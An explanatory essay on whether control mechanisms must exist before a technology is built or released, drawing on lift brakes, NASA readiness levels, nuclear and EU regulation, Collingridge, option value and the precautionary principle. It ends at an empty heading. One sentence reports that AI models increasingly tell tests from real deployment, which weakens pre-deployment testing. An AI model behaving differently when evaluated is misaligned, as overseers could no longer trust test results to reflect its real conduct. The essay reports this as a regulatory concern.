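# Must controls come before the technology? Precaution in engineering, regulation and AI

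## What it means to require a control in advance

A control-first requirement is a rule that a specified control mechanism must exist and be shown to work before a specified stage of a technology's development begins. A control mechanism is anything that lets people limit, correct or stop the technology. European law on lifts and American law on nuclear power plants each contain such a requirement. Some scientists and campaigners want one for advanced AI because they think nobody should build a dangerous technology until the means of controlling it exist.

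The claim that a control must exist before a technology is built can mean several things. "Build" can mean to design the technology, assemble it, switch it on or sell it. "Control" can mean a brake or a permit. "Exist" can mean that an engineer has a drawing, or that the device has worked for years. People can therefore consistently accept the claim on one reading and reject it on another. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a lift needs a brake before the public rides in it, but hardly anyone thinks engineers should have waited for a perfected brake before building any hoists.

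### The stages of development

Most technologies pass through research, design, building, internal use and release. Researchers find the principles, designers turn them into a plan for a particular thing, and the builder makes it. During internal use the builder runs it for its own purposes, and at release other people get it.

For an AI model, research is work on methods, and design means choosing a network, a dataset and an amount of computing power. Building the model is called training. Software adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of connections inside the network until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main phases. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or sound so that it picks up general knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or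 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An agent is a model that a developer has given tools, such as a web browser and a memory, so that it can pursue a goal with little supervision. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to improve alignment.

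The stages are less distinct for AI than for machinery. A newly installed lift does not run until somebody starts it, so building and operating are clearly separate. A model in reinforcement learning has to produce outputs before anyone can reward them, so it is already running, in a restricted setting, while its developer is still building it. Developers also alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. For AI, a rule that applies "before first operation" therefore has to apply before training or before a named point within it.

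Internal use also matters more for AI than for lifts. A company can use a finished model for its own research or software without ever releasing it, and a requirement that takes effect only at release does not cover that use. Outsiders know little about how companies build and safeguard their most advanced models, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is particularly true of systems deployed internally.

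### Inside the device, around it, or by rule

Some controls are part of the device. A lift has a brake, and a nuclear reactor has control rods, which slow the chain reaction. Others surround the device, like the containment building around a reactor or the walled shaft with locking doors around a lift. Others are rules about use, such as requiring a licence to operate the device or an inspection certificate before a lift can be used.

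AI has all three kinds of control. Developers build one into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. They also place filters around the model that detect and block harmful inputs and outputs. A company policy or a statute that forbids release without approval is a control by rule.

Safety engineers also sort these measures by how they work. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and put them into four groups: inherently safe design (making the thing itself less dangerous), safety reserves (making it stronger than it needs to be), safe fail (arranging for it to fail harmlessly) and procedural safeguards. The division above, which sorts measures by where they sit, is more useful for questions of timing because a control's location affects how early it can exist.

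A legislature can write a licensing rule decades before the machine it covers exists. An engineer needs at least an estimate of what the machine could do before putting up a barrier, and needs a design before building a control into it. Rules are therefore the easiest controls to have in advance, but a rule by itself stops very little, because whoever decides whether to grant the licence needs a test that separates safe machines from unsafe ones. Someone who says that controls for a future technology are already in place may mean only that a licensing procedure exists.

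Engineering regulation also ranks controls by how reliable they are considered to be. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers machinery, manufacturers must first remove a hazard through design or reduce it as far as they can, then add protective measures against the remaining danger, and only then warn users about whatever risk is left. They must follow this order even when a warning would be cheaper.

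Releasing a model can also remove controls on it. A filter works while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone can run it without the filter. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and users can more easily remove the safeguards built into them. A developer could therefore have every control in place before such a release and lose most of them soon afterward.

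### How early: the case of the lift brake

A requirement to have a control in advance can take three forms. The weakest requires the control before the technology is released. A stronger one requires it before the technology is first operated or, for AI, before training begins. The strongest requires it before research begins.

People switch between talking about research, development and deployment without noticing. In October 2025, a statement quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* called for a ban on the "development" of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology can be "deployed safely", and a signatory writing in Asia Times described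 a call for research to stop.

The brake that catches a lift when its rope breaks shows how much the choice matters. According to IEEE REACH's *The Electric Elevator* (2019), people had used hoists in mines, warehouses and building sites for centuries before Elisha Otis demonstrated his "safety elevator" in New York in 1854. Otis rode a platform up four storeys and had the suspension rope cut, and the platform stayed in place. His device was first used in a passenger lift on 23 March 1857, in a Manhattan department store (Time, 2017).

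Otis had shown the brake in public three years before the shoppers stepped into the car. That satisfies a requirement to have the control before release, at least if release means opening a lift to the public. It is less clearly satisfied if carrying mill workers counts as release. Gray reports in *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* that a lift in a cotton mill at Belper in England, part of a building from 1803/04, carried workers as well as goods, and that its owners added a safety gate and automatic stops at some point in the following three decades, probably because of accidents. Those devices did not protect against a broken rope. A requirement to have the control before first operation was not met, since hoists had already been running for centuries.

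The research version fails too. Otis proved his brake by standing on a working hoist. If someone had forbidden all work on hoists until a reliable brake existed, he would have had no hoist to test it on. The strongest version generally has this problem, though its seriousness varies with the technology. A brake has to be tried on something that falls, but engineers can use a short drop and a sack of sand. The problem is most serious when they can't test a control on anything smaller or safer than the real thing.

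Today's lifts do much better on the same test. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), installers may put a lift on the market and into service only if it meets a list of safety requirements. The car must have a device that prevents free fall and is independent of the ropes or chains that hold the car up. The installer must also design the lift so that nobody can start it unless this device is in working position. For each finished lift, the control comes before both release and ordinary operation. The Directive still allows demonstrations like Otis's, because exhibitors may show a lift that breaks the rules at a trade fair if a sign states that it does and they protect the people nearby.

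Whether the brake came before the lift depends on whether one means lifts as a kind of machine or one lift in one building, and this is as true now as it was in 1857. The first lifts had no existing brake to borrow, but every lift since has been able to use earlier designs. It therefore matters whether a new frontier model is more like another lift or the first one. Its developer reuses methods and safeguards from earlier models, which makes it more like another lift. But new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and safeguards that were adequate for the last model may not work against them. Neither comparison holds for every model, so a rule would need some way to tell routine successors from models that differ substantially from earlier ones.

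### What it takes for a control to exist

NASA has a scale for this. A researcher there, Stan Sadin, devised the first version in 1974, and in the 1990s the agency adopted the present form with nine "technology readiness levels", as NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* relates. The criteria for leaving each level, in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, show how much ground the word "exists" can cover:

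| What "exists" means | NASA levels | Evidence at this point |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | 1–2 | A peer-reviewed paper on the underlying principles, then a written account of feasibility and benefit |
| A tested design | 3–7 | Laboratory results, then tests of components and prototypes in increasingly realistic surroundings |
| A control proven at full scale | 8–9 | Tests of the final product in its final form, then records of success in an actual mission |

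The grouping into three is looser than NASA's own scale, but the ends of the table show two ways a requirement can go wrong. If a rule accepts level 1, a publication is enough to satisfy it, and almost any technology could pass. A rule that requires level 9 before first operation is in effect a ban, because a technology reaches level 9 only by operating successfully.

The case of Hugh Baines, a Manchester architect, shows why having an idea for a control is not enough. In 1856 he patented a lift brake designed to work in a similar way to Otis's. In April 1857 he fitted one to an existing warehouse lift, rode to the top floor with three other people and had the ropes disconnected. The brake failed and the car fell 60 feet, killing one person and seriously injuring two. Baines maintained that earlier tests had succeeded.

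Even a record of success in use has limits, because a control that works on sound equipment may fail when the equipment is damaged. In December 1859 Otis advertised that "not a single" accident had befallen his improved lifts. In February 1861 one of them fell from the fifth floor of a New York factory after workers replaced its rope and failed to secure the new one. The brake caught only at the second floor, and the shock killed an employee. Otis reported that the car's bent frame had kept the safety spring from working.

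American nuclear law takes a middle course that partly addresses this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements*, an applicant may show that a safety feature works through analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination of these. The evidence must cover the full range of conditions over the plant's lifetime and how parts of the plant affect one another. For new safety features, the Code also provides for a "prototype plant", which matches the planned design in all features and size but may have extra protection during testing. Engineers can then test an unproven control at full scale while controls they already trust provide protection.

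Proof that a control works can also lapse. On NASA's scale, a major improvement to a proven fuel cell starts again at level 1, while the old design keeps its level 9. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that worked on last year's AI model does not keep its rating when the developer substantially changes the safeguard or the model. Tests of AI are also weaker evidence than tests of lifts, because a lift car falls in the same way whether or not it is being inspected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment.

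### The questions that any such rule must settle

Anyone drafting a control-first requirement has to decide which harm it addresses, which stage it delays, how much proof is enough, who judges the proof, and what happens if the proof never comes. The lift Directive specifies all five, so it is a useful standard for judging vaguer proposals.

The harm is free fall or uncontrolled movement of the car, which is specific enough for an engineer to test by cutting the power, loading the car and seeing what happens. "Loss of control of AI" is harder to turn into a test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists defining a system's purpose, building the system and checking that it works as specified as separate areas of research, and the checking can be no better than the definition.

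The Directive's requirements apply when a lift is marketed and put into service. One way the Directive allows installers to prove compliance is a final inspection by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess lifts. The inspectors run the lift empty and at maximum load, check the safety devices with the power off, and load the car to 1.25 times its rated load. If they refuse the certificate, they must give detailed reasons and state what the installer has to correct. The installer may choose the body at the outset but must return to the same one after a refusal, which limits shopping around.

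The Directive also provides for cases where the technology of the day cannot meet some of the safety objectives, so the builder cannot prove that the machine meets them. The builder must then come as close to the objectives as possible, and the lift goes ahead with the best control available. That may be tolerable for a machine whose worst failure kills the people in one car. Where a technology's worst failure could be far larger, lawmakers could choose the opposite default and prohibit the technology until its builder provides the proof, however long that takes.

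Even if a rule doesn't say who bears the burden of proof, someone has to produce the evidence. When evidence is missing, the work stops if the burden is on the builder but continues if it is on the objector. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before scientists have proven it, and many of its supporters want to move the burden from objectors to builders.

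## Why timing matters: early ignorance, late entrenchment and harm that cannot be undone

Evidence about a technology's dangers is hardest to produce while the technology is young, whoever bears the burden of proof. By the time the evidence is good, people have often built so much around the technology that they can change it only slowly and at great cost. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Requiring controls in advance is one response, but Collingridge preferred another. Economists had already begun to work out when waiting for better information is worthwhile.

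### Collingridge's dilemma

People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge thought people rarely have the knowledge and the power at the same time. His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a non-renewable fuel. Today anyone can see these effects, but changing how people design and use cars is hard.

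According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people turn it into products, deploy them widely and build them into economic and social life. The same process makes the technology hard to change, because other things come to depend on it. A town that wants fewer cars, for example, may have to move its shops or run more buses.

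Planners can make this worse by trying to be careful. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners fear a shortage of electricity more than a surplus, so they assume demand will be high and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and demand rises as forecast. Meanwhile, smaller generators and more efficient use look like riskier investments. Competition has a similar effect when rival firms or countries race to improve one technology and nobody explores the alternatives.

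Early ignorance was not much of a problem for lifts because everyone knew that ropes break. For much the same reason, a lawmaker in 1908 could have required cars to have good brakes, but could hardly have required a device to clean the exhaust. A control-first requirement usually has to name the harm the control addresses, so it covers only harms that somebody can foresee.

Some technologies' consequences are easier to foresee than others', however. Croy complains that Collingridge never explained how to tell whether a technology is really new, and gives the electric car of 1990 as a hard case. Nobody could predict all its consequences, but they were far easier to predict than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

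### Keeping decisions easy to correct

Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma relied on better prediction and were hopeless. Decision theorists usually ask people to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and choose the option with the best average result. Early in a technology's life, people can't complete the list. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance and, following the philosopher Karl Popper, held that nobody can prove such a decision right in advance.

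Collingridge therefore wanted decisions to be "corrigible", or easy to correct. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon eliminate. He regarded this as equivalent both to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

Collingridge's advice favours small projects over large ones. He studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he took from them: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Projects like these may be cheap to run at full scale, but correcting a mistake takes years and wastes a large investment. Collingridge concluded that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. For some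 technologies this is stricter than requiring controls first, because it rules them out even if a control exists.

Being able to correct a mistake costs money, and Croy argues that Collingridge's own premise makes it impossible to judge how much to spend. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, or known whether the coming mistakes would be serious enough to justify the expense. People searching for a cure for AIDS might reasonably accept a less flexible programme if it found one sooner. Croy advises developing several options when little is known and making sure that some of them can be corrected.

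This is a good objection to the idea that corrigibility needs no prediction. It is weaker against the practical advice, because people can see a project's lead time, size and capital cost before they know much about its harms. Some controls also work against harms that nobody has identified. An engineer who doesn't know what will go wrong can still fit an off switch, and a manufacturer can keep a list of buyers in case it has to recall the product. These general controls are the easiest to require early, but they only help if switching the machine off also ends the harm.

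### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to value keeping a choice open. This is now called quasi-option value, the value of the information someone gains by putting off an irreversible decision.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest to show why it can be worth delaying a decision that cannot be undone. An owner who preserves the forest today can still clear it for farming later, but clearing it is irreversible. If the owner will learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, perhaps because it contains useful genetic material, that is a reason to wait. Conventional cost-benefit analysis misses this because it compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever.

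The same reasoning applies to a technology that might be dangerous. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case building it in either period causes irreversible harm of 200. For simplicity, a benefit next period counts as much as a benefit now. Building now brings benefits of 20, but the expected harm is 10% of 200, which is also 20, so building now has an expected value of 0.

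Now suppose the builder waits one period, and research during that time shows for certain whether the technology is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that it is safe, and the builder then goes ahead and collects the remaining benefit of 10. If it is dangerous, the builder abandons it and loses nothing more. The expected value of waiting is therefore 9.

If the danger can be discovered only by building, the builder learns nothing by waiting. Building for the one remaining period would bring a benefit of 10 against an expected harm of 20, so the builder does not build, and waiting is worth 0.

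The result changes again if the builder can stop the harm after one period at a loss of 20. Building now brings 10 in the first period, followed by a 90% chance of another 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, so it is worth 10 + 9 − 2 = 17.

| Situation | Build now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm, and waiting reveals the danger | 0 | 9 |
| Nobody can undo the harm, and only building reveals the danger | 0 | 0 |
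| The builder can stop the harm after one period for 20 | 17 | 9 at most |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B is the uncertain value of building in the second period, E means the average over all the possibilities, and not building is worth 0, the formula becomes:

quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

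The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then chooses. The second is the best result for someone who has to choose without learning them. In the example these are 9 and 0, so the quasi-option value is 9. It cannot be negative, because a person who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

Waiting can be the wrong decision even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the chance of danger in the example is 2%, building now is worth 16 and waiting is worth 9.8, so the builder should go ahead even though the harm is irreversible. At 7%, building now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 9.3. A builder using a conventional analysis would wrongly go ahead because 6 is more than 0. Waiting becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 5.3%.

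### Harm that nobody can undo

In the example, the choice also depends on how irreversible the harm is, measured by the cost of stopping it. Building now is much better than waiting if that cost is 20, equally good if it is 100, and worse if it is higher. Waiting can therefore be better even when the harm isn't strictly permanent, as long as ending it would cost far more than the builder gains by starting early.

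In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and every loss is in some sense irreversible. OECD economists likewise note that irreversibility has many gradations. A new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one and look much the same, but its ecology will be different. A rule that applies only to "irreversible" harm will lead to arguments about such cases unless it also specifies how much restoration would have to cost for a harm to count.

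Delay can cause irreversible losses too. According to the OECD chapter, a government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming in the meantime is also irreversible. Similarly, a regulator who delays a medicine to learn about its side effects cannot help patients who die before it arrives. Quasi-option value favours whichever choice leaves the other one open, so it does not always favour caution about technology.

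Researchers have rarely measured how much the value of waiting matters in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. The effect was much smaller than that of more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. This suggests that the value of waiting may not decide a case, though forests are a poor guide to technologies with a small chance of an enormous loss.

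### Learning without building

Waiting for information also makes sense only if the information will arrive without the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. For example, a government can send biologists to find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without cutting down the trees. In dependent learning, the development itself produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think independent learning is more common in environmental decisions.

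Even when learning requires building, a small project may be enough. Suppose that in the example a pilot at 1% of full size would reveal whether the technology is dangerous and could do only 1% of the harm. The pilot would be worth about 8.9, almost as much as learning without building. But if the pilot could set off the full harm of 200, it would be worth about −10.9, and the builder would do better to abandon the technology. A small test is therefore useful only if the harm it could cause is also small. An explosion contained in a laboratory meets this condition, but an escaped virus may not, because it can spread.

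The pilot also has to be big enough to reveal something. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) assumes that more development gives a better chance of learning its effects. Someone who cuts down a few trees, for example, learns little about whether a species in the forest will go extinct. In the paper's model, a person can learn both by waiting and by building, and the prospect of learning by building often leads to partial development. Where only a full-size test would be informative, the builder can add protection instead of starting small, as with the "prototype plant" in American nuclear law.

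Economists who study AI disagree partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that if society can learn about the risks of a technology such as generative AI over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly when that productivity grows faster. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that their model assumes society learns about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and asks what follows if harms show up only in use.

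In Gans's model, wider adoption in the first period makes it more likely that any harm comes to light before the second. If society can reverse adoption, full adoption may be worthwhile even when people expect a loss at first. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 per period. Society then loses 2 on average in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, so there is a 60% chance that society keeps it and gains 10 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is −2 + 6 = 4, compared with 0 if society never adopts it.

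Gans finds that if society cannot reverse adoption, even people who expect the technology to do more good than harm have reason for caution. They may do best to adopt it partially and see what happens. He has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he compares these harms to those of earlier information technology. His case for faster adoption does not extend to an irreversible catastrophe, and people disagree about whether researchers can learn about such dangers in AI without building it.

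Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from time. In their model, a firm can scale a technology up but never down, and it may care less than the public does about the harm. They propose an "adaptive speed limit": the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model does better in the worst case, whatever extra information the firm has and however strongly it favours risk. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy later. The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and can enforce a hard limit, which real regulators may struggle to do.

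Koh and Sanguanmoo also model a second benefit of going slowly, which is that people have time to make the technology safer. This is closer to the argument for control-first requirements than quasi-option value is. In the example with the 10% risk, suppose nobody learns anything during the waiting period but engineers finish a control that removes the danger. Waiting is then worth 10 minus the cost of the control, even if the technology would have been safe without it. The benefit depends on somebody working on the control in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that mitigation gets no easier as the technology grows, which gives regulators a reason to limit its scale while the work continues.

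### Trial and error, and the errors people survive

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error against "trial without error", the idea that nobody should try anything until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. He argued that people discover most dangers by trying things, so a society that forbids risky trials stops learning. In his view, it also becomes less safe, because technologies that cause some harms prevent others. A new drug, for example, may have side effects but also treat a dangerous disease.

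Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. He accepted that anticipation works when people understand a danger well and know how to prevent it. When they don't, he preferred to build wealth, knowledge and other general resources for dealing with whatever goes wrong. Money spent on preventing a danger that never materialises can't be used to deal with other dangers.

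The history of lifts gives him some support. The accident of 1861 exposed a weakness in Otis's brake that his demonstrations had not revealed, and every later builder could learn from it.

Trial and error only works if people survive the error and can tell what caused it. When a lift falls and kills its passengers, the rest of the industry can still improve the design. If an error destroyed the society that made it, nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Even a small risk of ruin adds up over repeated trials. Someone who takes a 1% risk 100 times has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Harms that develop slowly cause a different problem, because people may have committed themselves to a technology long before they notice the error. Collingridge also favoured trial and error, but he wanted it arranged so that mistakes would do little damage and be found quickly.

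A supporter of Wildavsky could reply that large failures usually follow smaller ones, which give engineers warnings they can act on. That is true of many machines, so the disagreement is about whether a particular technology's small failures resemble its large ones closely enough to teach anything about them. If they do, trial and error can reduce the risk before the stakes get high. But if the worst failure appears only at full scale, a long record of well-handled minor accidents may create false confidence.

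### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another approach, differential technological development, in a 2002 article on existential risks. He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more work on vaccines, diagnostics and protective equipment, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as long as possible. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology that was feasible and commercially valuable, but he thought people could influence which technologies came first.

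Differential development has an advantage over simply waiting. A builder who waits for a control loses the technology's benefits in the meantime, and finishing the control sooner reduces that loss. Governments and charities can also fund protective work without first getting everyone to agree to stop the dangerous work. The weakness is that differential development only improves the odds that the control will arrive in time. If the protective work falls behind, nothing holds up the dangerous technology, as a control-first requirement would.

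The main objection is that protective work often cannot be separated from dangerous work. Scientists developing a vaccine usually have to study the virus, and what they learn about how it infects people could help someone make the virus more dangerous. Otis needed a working hoist to show that his brake worked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helps developers align AI models, but it also makes the models more useful and therefore more profitable to build. A good control can even speed up the technology it was meant to restrain, since customers and regulators are more willing to accept a machine that seems safe.

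The objection is more serious for some projects than others. Better masks and air filters protect people from both natural and engineered diseases, and they offer little help to anyone trying to engineer a disease. Funders can give priority to projects like these. Developing a control before the technology is harder when engineers can test the control only on the dangerous technology itself.

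## What the precautionary principle demands, and whether it is coherent

People don't know how likely many newer technologies, unlike lifts, are to cause harm, or even whether they can. A government that wants controls in advance therefore has to justify them without proof, usually by appealing to the precautionary principle. Critics reply that weak versions of the principle require almost nothing, while strong versions forbid every option, including caution.

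### Four versions of the principle

The principle comes from Germany, where it is called the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (*Vorsorge* means taking care in advance). Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces it to clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s, and the federal government named it a guiding principle of environmental policy in 1976 and again in 1986. It goes further than preventing damage that is reasonably likely. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, the state may act on plausible or serious signs of a risk, and whoever causes the risk must then refute those signs. The response must be proportionate and can be anything from collecting information to a ban. One law that applies the principle requires operators of industrial plants that need a permit to take precautions against harmful environmental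 effects.

Governments adopted a weaker version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. When there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions at all complies with this, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

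In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, campaigners and others agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof, and anyone applying the principle must examine all the alternatives, including not going ahead.

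The European Union's founding treaty mentions the principle without defining it, so the European Commission published its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) to explain how it meant to apply the principle. The Communication allows precautionary measures only after someone has identified a possible harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can but still cannot determine the risk. The measures must be proportionate to the level of protection the Union has chosen and consistent with those it has taken in similar cases. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, though health counts for more than money, and must review the measures as the science develops. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response and sometimes disproportionate, and doing nothing can also be the right decision.

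The European Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. Companies must show that drugs, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For other products, officials may put the burden on the producer in particular cases, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

### Harm, evidence and response

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that all such formulations of the precautionary principle have the same structure. Each has a damage condition (what harm the activity might cause), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be that it would cause that harm) and a remedy (what people should then do). Changing any of the three produces a new version of the principle.

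| Version | Harm | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1976 | Damage to the environment | Plausible or serious signs | Anything proportionate, from research to a ban |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Unspecified "precautionary measures", with the burden of proof on the proponent |
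| Brussels, 2000 | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | An identified effect and an inconclusive scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, reviewed as evidence arrives |

A version of the precautionary principle is stronger if it covers smaller harms, accepts weaker evidence or requires a more drastic response. Manson examined an extreme version he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough reason to take precautions against it. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The standard objection to the wager is that some other god might punish people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, it is always possible that a precaution will itself lead to catastrophe.

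The obvious fix is to require some real evidence before the principle applies, but Turner and Hartzell show that this can go too far. The more evidence a version requires, the fewer uncertain cases it covers, and those cases are the reason for having the principle. No formula gives the right threshold, so lawmakers have to choose one, and their choice decides most of the disputed cases.

A control-first requirement is one form the remedy can take. Neither Rio nor Wingspread contains one. Wingspread comes closer because it puts the burden of proof on the proponent, but it does not specify a control or the stage at which one must be in place. Turner and Hartzell note that a "precautionary measure" could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size or repairing the damage afterwards. A company could therefore set up a compensation fund and claim to have taken precautions.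 German permits for industrial plants and European approval of medicines are much closer to control-first requirements, because legislators turned the principle into a condition for going ahead.

The strength of a version of the precautionary principle is therefore a poor guide to whether it requires controls first. A permanent ban is more drastic than a requirement for controls first, since no control would lift it. But a lawmaker could also require controls first for only a few catastrophic dangers and leave everything else alone.

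When precaution is applied matters as much as how strong it is. In *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, finds that the EU uses the principle mainly as a safety net, banning or restricting products after they are on the market. By then people may depend on them, as with plastics, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The institute wants governments to apply precaution during research as well, for instance by making funding conditional on studying the risks, as a Dutch nanotechnology programme did. This duty to look for harm early could make a later control-first requirement more precise.

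### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version gives no guidance because it is paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Suppose the rule is that nobody may do anything that could seriously harm health or the environment until they have shown it to be safe. A regulator applying this to a new nuclear power station has to refuse permission. But refusing could also cause serious harm, because the country may burn more coal instead, and the regulator can't prove otherwise. The rule therefore forbids the refusal as well.

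Sunstein thinks many people still find the principle helpful because they consider only some of the risks. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, describes two of the psychological causes he suggested. People dislike losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, so the harm a technology might do seems worse than the benefits they would miss without it. Many people also believe that natural things are safer than artificial ones, although some natural things, such as tobacco, are harmful.

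A thought experiment in the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* shows how large the overlooked benefits can be. A modern regulator who knows about climate change must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Global warming seems like sufficient reason to refuse, but steam power also began the growth that brought most people out of poverty, and it contributed to political changes that extended their rights. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted either result.

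Sunstein's objection is half of what Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), calls the dilemma objection. The objection is that weak versions of the principle are true but trivial, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves.

The charge of triviality is the weaker half of the objection. Opponents of regulation do sometimes ask for conclusive proof, and the Rio version is a reply to them. Turner and Hartzell think its drafters had in mind sceptics who wanted to postpone limits on greenhouse gases until the evidence was complete. The Rio version doesn't address the claim that there is no evidence of danger, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two precautions.

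Most defenders have focused on the charge of contradiction, and Steel finds several of their replies inadequate. Some defenders would apply the principle only to dangers supported by a minimum of evidence, but the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of a precaution are equally well supported. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger it addresses. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection can treat resistant bacteria as a separate matter. Steel objects that no sensible policy on antibiotics can ignore resistance.

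Other defenders argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the harm a dangerous technology does counts for more than the benefits people lose without it. A government can't rely on this argument, because imposing a regulation is also an action, and if the regulation kills people, the government has caused harm too.

### Reserving the principle for catastrophes

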